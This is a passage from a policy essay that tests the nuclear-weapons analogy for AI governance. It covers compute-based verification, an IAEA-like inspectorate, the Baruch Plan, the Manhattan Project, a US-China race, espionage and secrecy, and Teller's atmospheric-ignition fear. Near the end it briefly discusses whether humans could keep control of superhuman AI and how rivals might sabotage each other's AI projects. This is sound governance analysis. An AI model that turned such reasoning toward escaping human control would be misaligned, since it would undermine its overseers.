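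A rough calculation shows why this could work. Belfield discusses training runs of 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip, from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, the run would take about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts. Newer chips reduce the number needed, but a site of that kind is still much harder to hide than a file.

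But chips differ from fissile material in two relevant ways. The first is that the dangerous quantity changes. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays about the same from year to year because physics sets it. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as developers find better methods. If they learn to train the same model with a tenth of the operations, 2,900 of those chips will be enough, and inspectors will have to lower the threshold and visit many more sites. Chipmakers can also design around a threshold. Klyman and Piliero say that Nvidia repeatedly circumvented American export controls.

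The second difference is that a finished model can spread without the chips that trained it. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Even with radioactive material, inspectors can miss what a country does not declare. In the 1980s, they regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq worked secretly on a bomb elsewhere.

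Whether software is a relevant difference therefore depends on the objective. Chip counting could support a limit on the largest training runs. In a 2023 study that Hatz reviews, Baker thinks this could reduce verification to problems no larger than those nuclear arms control has handled, if people develop the methods in advance. To confirm that companies test models before release, inspectors would also need access to the models and the staff who built them. Chip counting would do almost nothing to stop people from sharing a model that is already on the internet.

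### Companies and state programs

Governments built the first nuclear weapons (the United States did so in a secret wartime program), while companies compete to build frontier AI. Kissinger and Allison put this difference first. They fear that companies will give too little weight to national interests when comparing risks and rewards.

An inspectorate can oversee privately owned facilities, however, if the government can and will bind the companies that own them. The IAEA inspects reactors that private utilities own in Japan, because the Japanese government signed the agreement and can require its companies to admit inspectors. Klyman and Piliero mention another precedent, the Outer Space Treaty, under which countries are responsible for what their companies do in space.

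The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan for regulating AI, and all three favor independent testing and a body led by the United States, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. By September the three companies were working on a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, AFP reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The same month, President Donald Trump had executives sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). None of this amounts to accepting foreign inspectors, and a body led by the United States would have trouble inspecting anything in China.

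Private development makes it harder to staff an inspectorate. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that a few companies control so much of the expertise and access that governments may depend on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. Komaitis proposes building many connected centers of expertise before any single global institution, as the internet's engineers did with technical standards. An inspectorate would also need that expertise, so it conflicts less with the network Komaitis proposes than the paper's title suggests.

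The three lists in the table omit a more important difference. The Nonproliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognizes accept inspections voluntarily, at civilian sites they choose. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so an AI inspectorate would have to start with two countries that were largely exempt from the treaty's inspections. The Americans and Soviets did inspect each other's missile sites, but under bilateral treaties such as the 1987 agreement that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. That agreement may be a better analogue than the IAEA for the first step with AI.

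### The objection that AI is general-purpose

Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the likenesses, chiefly because AI has so many uses. Generating nuclear power does not require enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and they say these two processes have no peaceful purpose. That is a slight overstatement, since France extracts plutonium to reuse as fuel. No similar line separates harmless AI from harmful AI, because a model that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

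On this view, the analogy misleads people into thinking that inspectors could find the AI equivalent of a bomb factory, and into underestimating how much countries would lose by limiting AI. A country can give up nuclear weapons without giving up much else, but a limit on AI could slow medicine and most other industries, so governments will resist it more. Klyman and Piliero would rather restrain behavior than technology. One of their models is a Cold War agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous maneuvers near each other. AI negotiators could adapt it to require notice of large training runs.

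The objection is decisive against having inspectors judge what a model is for. It is weaker against having them check only the size of a training run or whether a required test took place, since they can do either without knowing the model's purpose. But size is a crude measure of danger, and a size limit would also catch large models that nobody has reason to fear. The objection about cost remains, and it is a good reason to set the limit high.

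### What Hatz found in 43 works

Hatz reviewed the scholarly side of this debate by searching academic databases and the web for English-language works, using keywords such as "arms control" and "IAEA", and then following up their reference lists. Hatz kept 43 works, all of which draw on nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI.

Papers that compare AI with nuclear technology fall into four groups, according to the problem they address. The first covers the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists and governments first tried to control it. The second covers strategy between rival powers, including proposals to adapt nuclear deterrence. The third covers international institutions and agreements, and papers in this group often hold up the IAEA as a model or criticize it. The fourth and newest covers domestic safety rules, such as requiring developers to show that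 risks stay below a set level, as nuclear regulators do.

Hatz mainly argues that the analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. It can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted "mutual assured destruction" into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power avoids seeking dominance because rivals could sabotage its AI projects. It can also provide warnings about what failed, and make bolder options respectable, because serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under international ownership.

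This is a fair answer to critics who think a list of differences settles the matter. Concepts, at least, do not need a close match, since people can redefine a term from deterrence theory and then ask whether it applies. The case for bolder options is weaker. The 1946 proposal for international ownership shows that the idea was thinkable, but Neustadt and May would want to know why it failed before anyone treated it as encouragement. The review also cannot show how often the analogy misleads people, because Hatz left out works that discuss it without making recommendations or engaging enough with a nuclear case, and some of the analogy's critics write that way.

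Warnings need more similarity than Hatz allows. A past failure is a warning only if whatever caused it is present again.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then undersecretary of state, concluded that only an international authority with sole control of atomic weapons could prevent an arms race. Under its plan, the United States would share its nuclear secrets and eventually hand over its bombs, and no country could build its own. Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added that no country could use its veto to escape punishment for violations, and that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan and wanted the existing weapons banned and destroyed first. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

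Scholars have drawn at least three lessons from the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Kissinger and Allison conclude that great powers will not subordinate their sovereignty. They dismiss proposals for a global body to control AI as repeats of that plan, though they still want an agency like the IAEA. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and warn that rivals will find any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead just as unfair. Zaidi and Dafoe blame several causes, including excessive secrecy and domestic politics, but point out that the crisis briefly made radical ideas acceptable.

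The first lesson favors a modest agency, the second an early concession by the leader, and the third having a detailed draft ready for the next crisis. One failure cannot show which lesson is right. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might have refused even a generous plan.

The warning about locking in a lead is the easiest to check against the present. In 1946 only one country had the bomb. Today the United States and China lead in AI and, by Klyman and Piliero's figure, together control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Those two might tolerate a freeze on the size of training runs, but other countries might consider it unfair. Participants at the Barbados summit were already asking for regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, which led to the IAEA, offered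 a similar bargain: countries that accepted limits would get help in using nuclear energy. An AI inspectorate that also gave countries a share of the chips would resemble that offer more than Baruch's.

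## The test applied to AI and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who compare AI to it can mean different things. Some mean a crash program, in which a government spends whatever it takes to get a new technology within a few years. Others mean a race to get the technology before an enemy does, an effort to keep dangerous knowledge from rivals, or scientists warning about what they were building. These comparisons lead to conflicting advice. Someone thinking of the crash program will want to speed up, while someone thinking of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and later argued against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb, may want to slow down.

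In American policy, "Manhattan Project" has mostly meant the crash program and the race. The best-known proposal is in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every cognitive domain. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of other customers' orders. The bomb project had received a similar priority in September 1942.

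A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the order is about using AI for science. It links the national laboratories' supercomputers with government data, sets at least 20 research challenges in fields such as fusion and critical materials, and asks officials to look for international partners. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications.

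The label remains popular. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and Malmgren (2026) used the label in a headline, *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*. A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race for superintelligence and says, "We intend to win it."

None of this amounts to a secret, centralized program to build superhuman AI before anyone else. But the analogy matters most for proposals to create such a program, so this section applies the test to whether a government should launch one.

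### The wartime project in figures

Supporters draw the lesson that a government can get a decisive technology before its enemy by putting money, experts and authority into one secret program. Most of the wartime figures below come from *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a study by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

| | Manhattan Project | AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
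| Cost | $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta made about $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, mostly for data centers |
| Share of GDP | About 0.4 percent in 1944, the peak year | Equivalent to about 1.3 percent in 2025 |
| Workforce | 125,000 at the peak and about 500,000 in all | Spread across rival companies and their suppliers |
| Duration | Three years of major commitment, 6.5 years from the discovery of fission | More than a decade so far, with no set end |
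| Developers | One government program | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others |
| Deliverable | A working bomb | A changing range of general-purpose models |
| Customer | The U.S. government | Hundreds of millions of people, as well as companies and governments |

The Manhattan Project, like AI companies today, spent heavily on industrial facilities. About 80 percent of its wartime budget went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium and plutonium, and only 4 percent went to Los Alamos. Both efforts also depend on a small group of experts, and more spending cannot quickly enlarge that group.

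Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) is an early list of differences. The first is that physicists had worked out the principles of fission before the project started, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Martin and Halina argued that this made a crash program in AI a much riskier investment. There is still no full theory of intelligence, but the difference matters much less now because developers have since learned that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, so money can buy progress without such a theory.

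Their point about the goal still holds. Building a bomb was a well-defined problem, and after the Trinity test of July 1945 everyone on the project knew they had solved it. AGI has no such test, and without a clear definition of winning, a government will find it hard to tell when the race is over. The commission's definition first describes systems "as good as or better than" people, then systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard.

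Martin and Halina also noted that refugees from Europe had joined a strong generation of American physicists, and that the war allowed the government to put most of them on one project. AI experts still work for competing companies. This difference matters because a central program would have to persuade or compel them to move, and some foreign-born experts might not get security clearances.

The difference in funding has reversed since 2019, when no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's budget. Four companies now invest roughly ten times that budget in a single year, even after allowing for inflation since 2016. One of the best reasons for a government program in 1942 was that only a government would pay for the plants, and that reason mostly doesn't apply to AI now. A government could still do things that companies cannot, such as force rivals to pool their chips. But the Manhattan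 Project succeeded partly because it tried every promising method at once. Competing companies already do some of that, and pooling could lead them to try fewer methods.

The last difference they listed was the fear of Nazi Germany, which they thought no worry about AI could match. American officials now speak of China with some of the same urgency, though the two countries are at peace.

Martin and Halina accepted only one likeness, that the people who build a technology may have little say in its use. In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt left atomic policy to a small political committee, and the scientists were told to stay out of it. In June 1945 a group in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which warned of an arms race and opposed a military attack with the bomb. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, then drafted a petition to Truman.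 According to the Nuclear Museum, it asked that Japan hear the surrender terms and have a chance to accept them before the bomb was used, a milder demand than Szilard had wanted. Ord recounts that 69 others signed, that the petition never reached Truman, and that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, fired many of the signers.

In *Linkpost*, Langosco (2022) reviews a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of why these efforts failed. The study's strong conclusion is that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. Langosco accepts a weaker conclusion, that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved.

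AI researchers have more influence than the atomic scientists did, because they can speak publicly, resign, or start a rival company. A secret program would take away much of that influence, and it also might not spread power more widely. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies, who can decide almost alone to release a model, with the president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A central program could give one person control over both decisions.

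### The German bomb

Many of the scientists who worked on the bomb did so because they presumed, with good reason, that Germany was building one. German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938, and the German war office had a secret nuclear project by the following spring. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, told the British government that the most effective reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They wanted Britain to build one even if it never meant to attack with it.

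The Allies did little to verify the presumption. They repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor experiments, but Ord is surprised by how little they spied on the program itself. The Germans were competitive until 1942, and that April their experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans achieved this. But the German authorities then gave the work a lower priority, and they never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The large American effort began only in September 1942, when the race it was meant to win was largely over.

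In late 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a team of American investigators, went through the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's papers in newly captured Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Around the end of the year, Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project on ethical grounds, according to Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*.

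The work went on because it had acquired other purposes. Officials hoped to end the war with Japan without an invasion, and some wanted to show the Soviet Union what America could do. They had also already built the plants, and Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Rotblat later wrote that scientific curiosity was the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying.

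The news from Strasbourg changed little for Groves, who had always seen the bomb as a weapon to use, but it removed the original objective for scientists who had joined to deter Germany. Japan had only a small nuclear program and no prospect of a bomb, so there was no Japanese bomb to deter. If staff had listed the German bomb under Presumed and answered Alexander's question about it, they would at least have had a reason to choose a new objective openly in December 1944, though they might well have chosen to continue.

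Einstein, who had signed a letter to Roosevelt urging action, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord thinks it was reasonable to race, given what people knew at the time. He adds that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German program. Racing therefore probably made a German bomb more likely, but made it less likely that only Germany would have one.

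### A race with China

From the standpoint of an American president in December 2026, the three lists might read:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government says that it is in a race for superintelligence. | Is Beijing trying to build superhuman AI first, or mainly to spread AI through industry and the army? | China will race whatever the United States does. |
| Companies in both countries build the leading models. | Would a central program lengthen the American lead? | The first country to build superhuman AI will keep a decisive advantage. |
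| Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models. | How would Beijing respond if it discovered a secret American program? | Whoever builds superhuman AI first will be able to control it. |

People who think the race is real point first to the stakes. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Axios (2025) reported broad support in both American parties for outcompeting China. Chinese models are also close enough to American ones that the United States could lose its lead if it paused. Supporters can fairly add that nobody had proof of a German bomb program in 1940 either, and that waiting for proof would have been dangerous.

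Others think that a crash program meant to win a race would start one. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose "mutual assured AI malfunction" relies on the threat of sabotage, argued that China might also respond by starting its own project. The Soviet Union similarly expanded its bomb program after it learned of the Allied ones, and again after Hiroshima. A race may be particularly dangerous when the rivals are evenly matched, according to a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes. In that model, investment in safety can even raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

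Ignorance about a rival can have the same effect as competition. In late 1942 American scientists began to fear that Germany might use radioactive material from a reactor to poison food supplies. By mid-1943 some of them were working out which substances they could best use to do the same. They stopped only after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

Both sides of the argument about China rely on an if/then: if America launches a program, China will or will not change course. The companies will compete in any case, but competition for customers does not show that either government is seeking a decisive advantage over the other. A president could specify in advance what evidence would show this. During the war, Soviet physicists realized that the Americans must be working on a bomb when prominent scientists' names disappeared from the journals. Comparable signs today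 would include leading Chinese researchers disappearing from public view, Chinese companies no longer releasing their best models, or the state taking over large data centers with no obvious customers.

So far the public evidence fits a commercial race better than a secret state one. If a government thought the first country to finish would win everything, it would have little reason to let its companies give away their best models, though it could be running a separate program in secret. Beijing has a harder time telling whether the United States has a secret state program, because American companies already keep their methods secret for business reasons.

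### Szilard's secrets and Soviet spies

Szilard tried to keep nuclear knowledge from Germany years before the Manhattan Project began. Katja Grace studied these efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and its *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusions. Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and had the patent kept secret. Grace could not tell whether he meant to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither. Szilard had more success persuading colleagues to withhold their results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. In the spring of 1939, Joliot-Curie's team published its measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, and several countries then started weapons programs.

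Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Ord gives more weight to Szilard's success, after the French refusal, in persuading Enrico Fermi not to publish a finding that graphite worked well in reactors. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water instead, which left them exposed to the sabotage in Norway. The effect of withholding Fermi's finding is still uncertain, because Soviet scientists published the correct result in a prominent journal and the Germans seem to have missed it.

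Voluntary secrecy therefore worked best within one country, and Joliot-Curie's refusal alone was enough to release the most important result. In AI, many more people could refuse as he did, at companies and universities in several countries. A government program could impose secrecy on its own staff, as the Manhattan Project did, but the Manhattan Project still had spies.

In 1944 the head of the Soviet atomic program noted that his latest batch of stolen documents was about 3,000 pages long. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its own bomb.

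Ord uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to assess a plan some people have suggested for AI, which is to build more powerful systems first and work out how to control them just before they reach general intelligence. He thinks that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. The leader would then have almost no time for safety research, so it has to be done while the systems are being built. Ord admits that only the Soviets spied this well, helped by Western scientists' sympathy for communism, but he suspects that a belief in open technology could motivate people to leak in a similar way.

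A secret lead in AI is less secure than the American lead in 1945 was. Soviet spies stole instructions for building a bomb, and the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors before it could test one. Someone who steals a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. A program with a two-year lead, a long time in AI, might do a good deal of safety work, but it would be unwise to count on keeping that lead.

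### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth. It seemed possible that the heat would fuse nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans, and that the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than risk ending humanity.

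Teller's fear closely resembles fears about superhuman AI. A few experts working for one government had to judge a danger to everyone while under pressure to build the bomb before an enemy did. Winning the race would not have removed the danger. If Teller had been right, a German test could have destroyed the world as easily as an American one, so the United States would have had a strong reason to tell Germany what it had found.

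Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A reaction spreads only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it, and scientists could estimate both rates from known physics. Teller's alarming result came from very cautious assumptions, and further work soon convinced him and the others that the reaction would die out. A 1946 Los Alamos report found that the gas would lose energy faster than fusion produced it at any temperature.

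Ord is less reassured. Secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the wartime calculation, and the scientists who did it wanted the bomb to go ahead. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. They had spent longer on that calculation than on Teller's problem and knew more about the physics. Ord thinks the chance of a serious error should have been below 1 percent before anyone risked the atmosphere, and he doubts that it was.

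Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. No known law relates how developers train a model to whether people could still control it once it surpassed them, and tests on today's models may not show how a more capable one will behave. Ord suggests that the wartime project should have had one team argue against proceeding and another analyze the problem independently. A secret AI program could set up both teams, but they would have to rely on experiments on weaker systems, and fewer outsiders could point out what they had missed.
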